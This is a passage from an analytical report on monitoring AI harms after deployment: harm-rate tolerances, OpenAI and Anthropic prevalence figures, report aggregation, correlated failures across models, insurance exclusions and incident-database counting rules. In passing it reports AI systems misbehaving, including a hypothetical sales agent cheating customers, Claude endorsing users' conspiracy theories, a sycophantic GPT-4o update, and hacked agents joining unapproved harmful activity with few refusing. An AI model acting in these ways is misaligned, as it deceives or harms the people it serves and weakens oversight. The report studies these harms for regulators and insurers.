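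They propose tolerance-based monitoring instead, drawing partly on the Bank of England's rules for financial firms. The Bank accepts that some disruption to services will happen. It requires each firm to set an "impact tolerance" for every important service, the point at which disruption would become intolerable. A firm might decide, for instance, that its customers could manage without online payments for 12 hours but no longer. The firm must then be able to stay within that limit even in a severe but plausible scenario.

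For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies mean the same thing.
2. Developers measure each category continuously, which establishes a baseline.
3. Regulators set tolerances and require a report when the rate jumps above the baseline, rises for a sustained period or crosses a fixed threshold.

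Suppose human salespeople cheated 200 customers per million each month before the sales agent was deployed, and a regulator set the tolerance at 400. If the agent cheats 800 per million each month, the rate would exceed the tolerance in the first month, long before even a count by cause reached California's threshold.

Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, not its mere presence. Used alone, that trigger would miss a harm that was intolerable from the day measurement began, because the baseline would include it. It could also miss slow growth. A rate that rises by 2% a month doubles in about three years, even though no month differs much from the one before.

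An impact tolerance avoids both problems because it is a fixed limit, but somebody has to decide how much harm is too much. For a payment system, a firm can base that judgment on how long its customers can go without money. It is much harder to say what proportion of chatbot users would have to become dangerously dependent for the harm to be intolerable. A regulator would probably want to watch for abnormal changes from the start and add fixed limits as evidence about the harm improved.

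### What OpenAI has measured

The first two steps require data, and some developers have published a little. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the company's initial October 2025 estimates of how often users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
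| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal ideation) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, using roughly 800 million weekly users as the base; OpenAI did not. That gives about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two categories. Some people belong to more than one category, so the number of people in at least one could be from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal ideation, but OpenAI measured that separately.

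The estimates could be very inaccurate because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 300 people in a million are in an emergency, and a classifier catches 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, it adds about 400 false alarms. It would flag about 670 people in total, or 0.07%, which is more than twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases.

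These figures also describe signs of risk. OpenAI did not estimate how much harm ChatGPT had caused. Many people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would have them without a chatbot. In American government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which covers one week and includes only what people reveal to ChatGPT, but it shows how large the background rate is.

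The rate at which the chatbot responds badly to such people would be better evidence of its contribution. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, depending on the category. But for real traffic it gave only this reduction and not the rate itself, so an outsider can't work out how many vulnerable users still received a bad response. Whether a response meets the standards is also partly a matter of judgment. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

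### What Anthropic has measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, came closer to measuring effects. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", which it defines as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, their value judgments no longer being authentically their own, or their actions conflicting with their values.

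A chat transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who has a lot of power over what patients believe and do about their health. Whether that power harms patients depends on how the doctor uses it.

A small Claude model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer.

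The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had turned into real effects. They found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In another 0.018% or so, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". (The two groups might overlap slightly.)

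This is the best evidence of actual harm in either company's figures. The researchers point out that it is probably an undercount, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it. But some of these users might have ended the same relationships without Claude, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

The grading was also fairly rough. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The researchers caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

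The 0.076% is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users. The two figures also measure different things, so they should not be compared. Even converting one unit to the other requires more data. If every user had ten conversations a week and each flagged conversation came from a different person, 0.076% of conversations would mean 0.76% of users. If all ten of each affected user's conversations were flagged, it would mean 0.076% of users.

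Gomez and colleagues cite the study as showing that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase appeared in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that a shift towards riskier topics could not fully explain it. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people had started giving ratings. A regulator would have good reason to investigate such a rise, but not yet to blame the model for it.

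Looking at one conversation at a time can also hide harm that develops over weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI said that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, partly because the signals can be spread across many messages.

### Detecting group harm from individual reports

People who believe an AI system has harmed them are another source of data. A single report seldom reveals much about the system, so somebody has to combine many reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reporting systems which don't deliberately do this have had little effect beyond the individual reports. The American government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) deliberately combines reports of possible side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers.

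Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for deciding when such reports show that a system harms one group more than others. It works as follows:

1. Choose the groups to test, such as men aged 18 to 29, and find out what share of the system's users belong to each.
2. Choose a ratio, called β (beta). A group becomes a concern if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users.
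3. Each time a report arrives, update the evidence for every group.
4. Flag a group once the evidence against chance passes a set threshold, which is higher when there are more groups.

In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler for each group starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of the reports is above the limit. If it isn't, the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. With 29 groups and a 10% chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches $290. Unlike with an ordinary statistical test, the person running the database can check after every report without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

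A flagged group may just report harms more often, so the last step is to allow for differences in reporting. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and at least 17.5% of reports, a ratio of at least 1.75. If it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This conclusion depends on the 1.25 figure being right, and that figure has to come from outside the database.

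Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. With β set at 2, the gambling version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers knew this when they chose to look at myocarditis, so their result shows how quickly the test can confirm a suspected risk, not whether it would have found one that nobody suspected.

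The researchers also tested the method on 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders, to find groups whose members were often refused loans despite healthy finances. There was no database of complaints, so they simulated one under different assumptions about who would complain. With β at 1.2, the gambling version needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag its first group, whose true risk was about 1.7 times the average.

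A faster version of the test was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and applicants in the worst financial health were the most likely to complain, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times the population average. The test correctly identified these groups as overrepresented among the reports, but many of those reports did not involve the harm in question.

A more basic limitation is that the method compares groups, so if the sales agent cheated customers of every age, sex and race equally, no group would stand out. The same arithmetic might still work if customers were grouped by model. Suppose the agent's model served 10% of all customers who bought through AI agents but accounted for 30% of their complaints. If its customers were at most 1.5 times as likely as average to report a given harm, their risk would be at least twice the average. Customers seldom know which model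 they dealt with, though, so the firms would have to supply that information.

Harms also go unreported when people don't realise that something has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted. Someone who is grateful to a chatbot for exposing an imaginary conspiracy will not file a complaint. For harms of this kind, a regulator would need evidence from the conversations themselves.

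### Does the system cause the harm?

A rate across a population doesn't show what caused the harm, and this limits most of the figures above. But a developer can often find the cause by experiment. Suppose it gives a new model to ten million randomly chosen users while another ten million keep the old one. If 9,000 people in the first group and 7,000 in the second show signs of crisis, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

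False alarms matter less here too, because they should affect both groups about equally. But if the new model is warmer, people may tell it more about their troubles, and the count could rise without anyone being worse off. The developer could check for this by interviewing a sample of users from each group.

Such an experiment would not show which of the 9,000 people the new model had harmed. In a lawsuit, that could defeat a claim for compensation, as with the brokerage chatbot that misdirected 1,000 customers who could not be identified. A regulator does not need to identify the people harmed to decide whether the developer should withdraw the model.

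### What should the baseline be?

Many harms would have occurred without AI. A rate doesn't exclude these, but it does correct for a product's popularity, so a chatbot with a billion users doesn't look worse than one with a million just because more people use it.

The choice of comparison can still decide the result. An AI sales agent that cheats 800 customers per million does worse than human salespeople who cheat 200, but better than an older agent that cheated 2,000. The older agent is the right comparison when deciding whether to replace it, while human salespeople are the right comparison when deciding whether firms should use AI agents at all. If a regulator doesn't state the decision in advance, the developer can pick the more flattering comparison.

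Baselines are harder to find for chatbots because so many people already use them. National statistics on mental health can help, but they don't cover the same people or periods as a company's logs. Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by measuring new users' mental health when they sign up and again several months later, although people who are about to become ill may be more likely to start using a chatbot.

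### Who has the data?

Developers hold nearly all of the data, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also have the least incentive to report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention by publishing their estimates, while a company that never looked for harm could appear to have no problem. OpenAI and Anthropic also designed their own categories and graded conversations with their own systems.

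Without a common requirement, a regulator would have little to compare. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its methods develop. A simple remedy would be to require developers to run the old and new versions of a classifier side by side for a few months when they change it, so that the change of method isn't mistaken for a real rise or fall.

Privacy is an obstacle, since the relevant conversations are among the most personal that people have. The Anthropic study suggests it is manageable, because the researchers published rates and summaries of groups of conversations without showing any raw ones. An outside auditor could test the classifier on conversations that users had agreed to share, then let the developer run it on the rest and report only the totals.

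No single developer would see the total harm. If several companies' chatbots encouraged the same delusions, each company might find a rate below its tolerance. Incident reporting under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) can miss harm spread across banks in the same way. To find the total, a regulator would have to collect figures from all the developers, using the same categories and denominator.

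## How often AI failures share a cause

A regulator who collected harm rates from every developer would know the total harm, but not whether next year's harm is likely to be spread out or to happen all at once. That depends on how often failures happen together, and the more often they do, the more danger the regulator misses by counting them separately.

If 400 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $3 million fraud, their expected combined loss is $12 million a year, whether the frauds are independent or all happen together. But the standard deviation, which measures how much yearly losses vary around that average, is about $6 million if the frauds are independent and $119 million if they all happen together.

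Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose n firms each have a yearly loss with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the average correlation between two firms' losses is ρ (rho). Then:

Variance of the total loss = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here σ is about $300,000 for each firm. The bracket rises from 1 with no correlation to 400 with perfect correlation, which makes the standard deviation 20 times as large.

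| Average correlation between two firms | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 million | $6 million |
| 0.01 | $12 million | $13 million |
| 0.1 | $12 million | $38 million |
| 0.39 | $12 million | $75 million |
| 1 | $12 million | $119 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between failures at different firms more than doubles the standard deviation of the total across all 400. Anyone who compared only two of the firms would take them to be independent, but the 400 firms form 79,800 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

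Even so, the correlation alone doesn't determine the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that in one year out of 11, criminals find a new way to corrupt AI agents and each firm independently has an 11% chance of a fraud, while in the other ten years there are no frauds. The correlation between firms is then about 0.1. A bad year has about 44 frauds, costing about $132 million in total, and a loss of $1 billion is practically impossible.

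Suppose instead that each year there is a 10% chance that all 400 firms are running an identical version of one model, so that either all of them have a fraud or none does. In other years their frauds are independent. Each firm's risk is 1% in every year. The correlation is again 0.1 and the standard deviation is nearly the same, but about once in 1,000 years all 400 firms have a fraud and their customers lose $1.2 billion. An assessor therefore needs to know why failures coincide as well as how strongly they are correlated.

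### Three reasons for failures to coincide

Firms may run copies of one model and inherit the same fault. They may use models from rival makers that err in similar ways, perhaps because they were trained on much the same data. Or they may depend on the same provider, whose service stops. These failures differ in how soon anyone notices them and how much a backup helps.

| What the firms share | What goes wrong | Does a second provider help? |
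|---|---|---|
| One model | The same bad behaviour, possibly unnoticed for months | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Similar models from different makers | Many of the same mistakes | Only partly |
| A provider's servers | The service stops, and everyone notices | Yes, if the backup runs elsewhere |

A change to one model can reach all its users within days. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it about a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a flaw that could spread to every product built on a model. There appears to be no public count of the people it harmed, so the case doesn't show how much damage such a flaw causes.

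The hack of Hugging Face is more worrying in that hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity no operator had approved, and few refused (Tieman and Markou, 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*). Tieman and Markou warn that nearly identical agents can fail together. If the agents had been independent, an operator might have expected some to refuse and perhaps raise the alarm.

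Copies of a model don't always fail together, though. A fault they all share may cause harm only at firms where something else triggers it, as low stock seemed to do in the vending simulations.

### Do rival makers' models make the same mistakes?

A firm that distrusts one model can buy another, but the second may fail on the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

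Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. As models improve, they may therefore fail less often but share more of the failures that remain. Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may choose those more often.

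In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

With that correlation, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. This figure is nine divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, the same factor that appears in the variance formula. Adding more models would barely help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would provide only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

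All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have no clear answer, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that people found similarly difficult, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the original correlation.

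Two other comparisons also suggest that different models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a test question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

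Yet 98.4% of the Colombian questions were answered correctly by at least one model, so the models rarely all failed on the same question. It is still difficult for a user to know which model to believe.

Choosing a more varied set of models reduces shared errors a little. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, a rough test of whether they produce text in the same way. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, but the relationship was modest. Majority votes among five models chosen to be as different as possible gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than majority votes among equally capable sets.

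Using Kohli's 0.39 directly in the calculation for the 400 firms would be a mistake, because it describes models answering the same question, whereas two firms' agents meet different customers on different days. A correlation in errors per question need not produce the same correlation in losses per year. These studies also tested models that their makers have since replaced, mostly on questions with fixed answers. The studies are evidence against assuming that different makers' models fail independently, but they don't provide a value for ρ.

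### People whom every system rejects

Hiring offers evidence about decisions that affect people, because many employers screen the same applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows theoretically that a shared algorithm can worsen a group's decisions, but it does not measure how often this happens.

A year later, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems that share components reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended a good deal on how developers adapted it. This is reason to doubt that the sales agent would behave identically at all 400 firms.

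Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If every firm had used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would have received all the interviews and the other 75% none.

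Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. The same problem affects *Monocultural Biases*, a study by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026). They gave ten open models, each from a different developer, a job vacancy and two candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well.

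Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the new agreement probably came from better judgment, since the models became more alike in how they weighed skills and degrees. But post-training also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models, so an employer who replaced one with another would often have got the same bias. The share of applicants rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and sex.

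The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the applications were screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% would have been, given the average rejection rate of about 42%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, also more than independent decisions would produce.

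For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all rely on one screening company. The number of applicants whom every firm ignored was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the kinds of job, but the contrast suggests that sharing a vendor makes firms' decisions more correlated than they are in ordinary hiring.

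The correlation was far from complete, however. The researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Identical models explained only a small part of the correlation, because although the vendor had used 42 models at more than one employer, few people applied to two employers that shared one. A likelier cause is that the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models judged the same data. An assessor who asked only which model each employer used would have missed the shared data.

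The rejections in these records are the vendor's recommendations, and employers made the final decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out at all. Kim and colleagues' simulation offers some support for this doubt. When they limited each of 30 firms to one hire from a pool of 60 people, a shared model could change who got the jobs but not how many jobs there were. The people hired also got employers they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

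This argument doesn't apply to fraud or bad medical advice. Jobs are limited, so one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another. Nothing similar limits how many customers a faulty sales agent can cheat.

### Concentration and outages

How far one fault can spread depends on how many firms use each provider. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of deployments, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. The first figure is uncertain, because later in the same report they list the share of AI agents that rely on the same three model providers among the facts that nobody systematically tracks.

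If, as the figure suggests, the three providers served 80% of the 400 firms in the example, and did so in equal numbers, a fault at one provider would reach about 107 firms and cost $320 million. A fault shared by all three would cost $960 million, just below California's $1 billion threshold. Concentration on this scale makes large losses possible, but they would meet the statute's definition of a catastrophe only if one provider had an unusually large share or the average loss per firm were higher.

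Outages are easier to measure than bad behaviour. On October 20, 2025, a fault in an Amazon Web Services data centre region in Virginia disabled online services around the world, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports involving over 3,500 companies. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million.

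That failure began in cloud infrastructure, not in an AI model, so it is evidence only about the third kind of shared cause. It also shows that the number of companies affected is a poor guide to severity. Thousands of companies stopped working at once, yet the highest estimate of the insured loss was well under $1 billion. Insured losses exclude much of the damage, since many policies pay nothing for the first hours of an outage. A model that gave bad advice unnoticed for five months might affect fewer companies and cost much more.

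### What insurers are afraid of

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes him describing the second case as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Frauds that share a cause are harder to insure, partly because the insurer has to hold more capital. Suppose an insurer covers all 400 firms and keeps enough money to pay the loss it expects to see once in 200 years. That loss is $30 million if the frauds are independent and $1.2 billion if they all happen at once. The expected loss per firm is $30,000 a year in both cases. But if holding capital costs 8% a year, the insurer would have to charge each firm about $36,000 in the first case and $270,000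 in the second, before its other expenses. Few firms would pay $270,000 a year for $3 million of cover.

Since late 2025, many insurers have moved to avoid the problem. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability insurance. AIG, Great American and others also filed exclusions. Chubb has taken a narrower approach and limits its cover for widespread events, in which one failure affects many customers.

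Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where public documents showed any position, 53% of the combinations were offers of cover and 20% were exclusions. The rest were unclear. Yet no public product covered aggregation across policyholders, meaning the combined losses when one provider's failure hits many insured firms. (Whether one firm's own claims count together is a separate matter, which depends on its policy.)

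The study relied on insurers' public statements, often marketing, so it probably overstates how much they would pay. This makes the missing cover more striking, because insurers don't offer it even in their sales material. However, an insurer may prefer to handle a large shared risk through private reinsurance contracts, which a search of public products wouldn't find.

None of this evidence measures losses. An insurer can exclude a risk because it has paid many claims or because it can't estimate how many to expect, and it may use the same wording in both cases. A filing also costs little and gives the insurer a right it may never use. Leung and colleagues report that no insurer in their study had published loss figures for its AI cover, and that two prominent specialist insurers had sold such cover for less than two years.

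Some evidence suggests that insurers' attention doesn't follow the frequency of incidents. A companion study by the same team matched the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, but the team found no incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may simply attract less press coverage than deepfake fraud. Even so, insurers' apparent concern is a poor basis for estimating how often AI failures share a cause.

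### The case that the risk is manageable

Trout and colleagues include people from Aon, the insurer QBE and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI agents. They regard shared failures as serious, and some of them would profit from a larger market. But they also give several reasons why the danger may be smaller than it looks:

- Model providers run several families of model, which have different weaknesses.
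- Most developers of AI applications keep a backup ready with another provider.
- Companies rebuild AI systems so often that a hidden flaw may not last long enough to cause claims for decades, as asbestos did.
- Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but none had persisted or caused a major loss.

Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, has argued that AI alone does not create the usual single points of failure. This is persuasive for outages, because most AI services run on the same few cloud platforms as other software, and cyber insurers have modelled the failure of those platforms for years. Adding an AI agent to a firm that already depends on Amazon's cloud may not create a new single point of failure.

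The argument is weaker for a model that works badly but keeps running. A backup takes over when the main system goes down, but the sales agent never does. It closes deals and the firms' revenue rises, so nobody has a reason to switch. If a firm did switch, the studies of shared errors suggest that the new model might make some of the same mistakes.

Fast replacement shortens the life of an old fault, but each new version can bring a new fault to every customer at about the same time. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI spread a problem quickly and also removed it quickly. The total harm depends heavily on how long a fault lasts. The sales agent's customers lost $240 million a month, so they would have lost about $55 million if the developer had corrected the agent after one week.

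Insurers can also protect themselves without reducing the danger to anyone else. Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently manage shared AI failures by excluding them from coverage and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. This may well keep the risk to insurers low, but the insured firms and their customers bear whatever the policies don't pay, and a regulator who looked only at insurers' accounts would not see those losses.

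The evidence suggests that correlated AI failures are a real possibility but doesn't establish how often they occur. Laboratory studies find strong correlations and the hiring data show a moderate one, but neither concerns large financial losses. The record of actual losses is short and mostly private.

### What loss data would settle it

The absence of a major shared loss so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. If a fault that hits all 400 firms has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there is a 98% chance of none in two years and a 90% chance of none in ten. Insurers could sell AI cover profitably for a decade and still learn little about the risk of a major shared loss, which is their main worry.

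Smaller clusters would show up much sooner. For each claim, an insurer would need to record the model and version, the provider, when the fault began, and what the firm had changed. It would also need to count the insured firms that used the same model and made no claim, because a popular model will produce more claims even if it is safe.

Suppose ten models each serve 40 of the 400 firms, and four firms make claims in a year. If the claims were independent, the chance that all four involved the same model would be about one in 1,000. Four claims involving the same model would therefore be good evidence of a shared cause, though investigators would still have to rule out other explanations, such as that model being more popular in a risky industry. Investigators could use Bommasani and colleagues' comparison with independent decisions as a template for running this test on larger numbers.

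Leung and colleagues suggest a different test. They think concentration is the main obstacle to insuring AI, and they would take new limits on losses from a single provider, or new pools to share such losses, as early confirmation. They would reject that view if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The second condition is useful, but new limits or pools would mostly confirm that insurers are worried, which is already clear.

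Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and claims. They say American antitrust law doesn't prevent this and the main obstacle is competition, since each insurer would rather keep its data to itself. An insurer that saw one claim from each of several models might conclude that the claims were unrelated, while its rivals held the claims that would reveal the pattern.

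The most useful figure may be the share of the firms using a model that suffer losses after it develops a known fault. Investigators could begin to estimate this share before a disaster, using faults that did little damage. If a typical fault caused losses at 10% of the firms using a model, customers of the 400 firms would lose $120 million. The loss would exceed $1 billion only if the fault caused a fraud at more than five-sixths of the firms.

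## Whether incident boundaries can be drawn consistently

Counting how many AI failures share a cause requires a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. Lawyers have disagreed about this even when they had a signed insurance policy to work from, and the AI statutes leave "incident" undefined. The editors of public AI incident databases face the question with every new story, so their records are probably the best available evidence on whether people can draw these boundaries consistently.

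### How reports become incidents

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is a short record in which an editor describes what happened, and many reports may support it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reviewed the database's first two years. At that time, the database held more than 2,000 reports on more than 300 incidents, or roughly six reports per incident. Counting reports would mostly measure press coverage.

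*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. An editor looks for a specific event, for some harm or a near miss, and for an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. The editor then searches for an existing record of the event and, if there is one, adds the new report to it, even if the report concerns a later lawsuit or investigation. So if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database should still show one incident.

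This is easy enough when an event has a date and a place. It becomes harder when the same system keeps failing.

### Why the database introduced variants

McGregor and colleagues illustrated the problem using facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors were holding them back until somebody documented a case of mistaken identity. McGregor and colleagues then considered what would happen if somebody reported every mistake. Recording each one as a separate incident would create more editing, classification and investigation work than people could keep up with, but recording them all as a single incident would hide how often the system failed.

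"Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants" addressed this problem with the variant, an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. Each further misidentification at the checkpoints would be a variant of the first. The 37th variant of incident 512 would be numbered AIID:512.37. If editors recorded 1,000 misidentifications this way, a researcher could count one incident or 1,000 from the same records.

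In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues said they expected the curve of incidents to become vertical as companies released generative models. The database instead grew by about 300 incidents a year, from slightly over 400 that month to 1,460 by mid-2026. ChatGPT's weekly users increased about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. Harmful outputs very probably grew faster than the database did, so its size may depend more on what journalists report and editors can process than on how often systems fail.

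Two careful editors following the same guide could also apply the variant rule differently and count the sales agent case as one incident or 400. One editor could record the first firm as an incident and the other 399 as variants. The other could record 400 incidents, because Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident instead of a variant when merging would obscure distinct actors, locations or institutional responses, and the 400 firms are distinct actors.

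In practice, the count might depend on press coverage. If one newspaper exposed the whole fraud, an editor would probably write one record. If local papers covered 30 of the firms over five months, before anyone noticed that the firms used the same model, the database might end up with 30 incidents. The guide advises against calling an event a variant when nobody knows which system was involved.

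### Hard cases for editors

Some harms come as campaigns, such as one group's series of fake videos. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign as one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They also allow a second record for a part of the campaign that has, for instance, its own victim, date or consequences. Editors link the two records, but anyone who adds up the incidents counts that part twice. The October 2026 version of the guide introduced or clarified this rule, so part of any later rise in the count could come from the rule.

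Editors should not create a record for every post, image or transaction, which rules out 200,000 records for the sales agent. A smaller event gets its own record only if it is independently documented and the record would be useful to people searching the database. This test is sensible for an archive but has little to do with severity.

Editors who can't tell whether a report belongs to an existing incident are instructed to keep the report and ask for editorial review rather than guess. This probably makes the records more consistent, because a small group makes the difficult decisions, but that consistency doesn't show that other people would make the same decisions.

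Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of case that had already strained the database's methods by 2024, including harm without clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is uncertain when the algorithm began to influence decisions. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care because of the fraud accusations.

Boundaries are also hard to draw when similar incidents recur and reports lack the technical details that would distinguish them, as is often the case with Tesla crashes. Some of these crashes have their own entries, but another entry concerns a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Applying a death threshold to these entries would mean judging some crashes individually and others as a group.

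Aggregate harms may be the most difficult to divide into incidents, because they can be spread over thousands of people and undetectable in any one of them. Paeth and colleagues cite an entry alleging that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted an election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether the recommendations harmed any individual user, but the editors chose to record a harm to society.

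The current guide classes a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases as an "issue", the database's category for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. This category is a poor fit for harm that has occurred but is visible only in statistics. A study of the brokerage chatbot, whose victims nobody can identify, might be classed as an issue and so not add to the incident count. An editor could instead count the chatbot's use at that firm as one incident, but another editor might not.

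### A monitor that groups the news

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gets its data from Event Registry, a software platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

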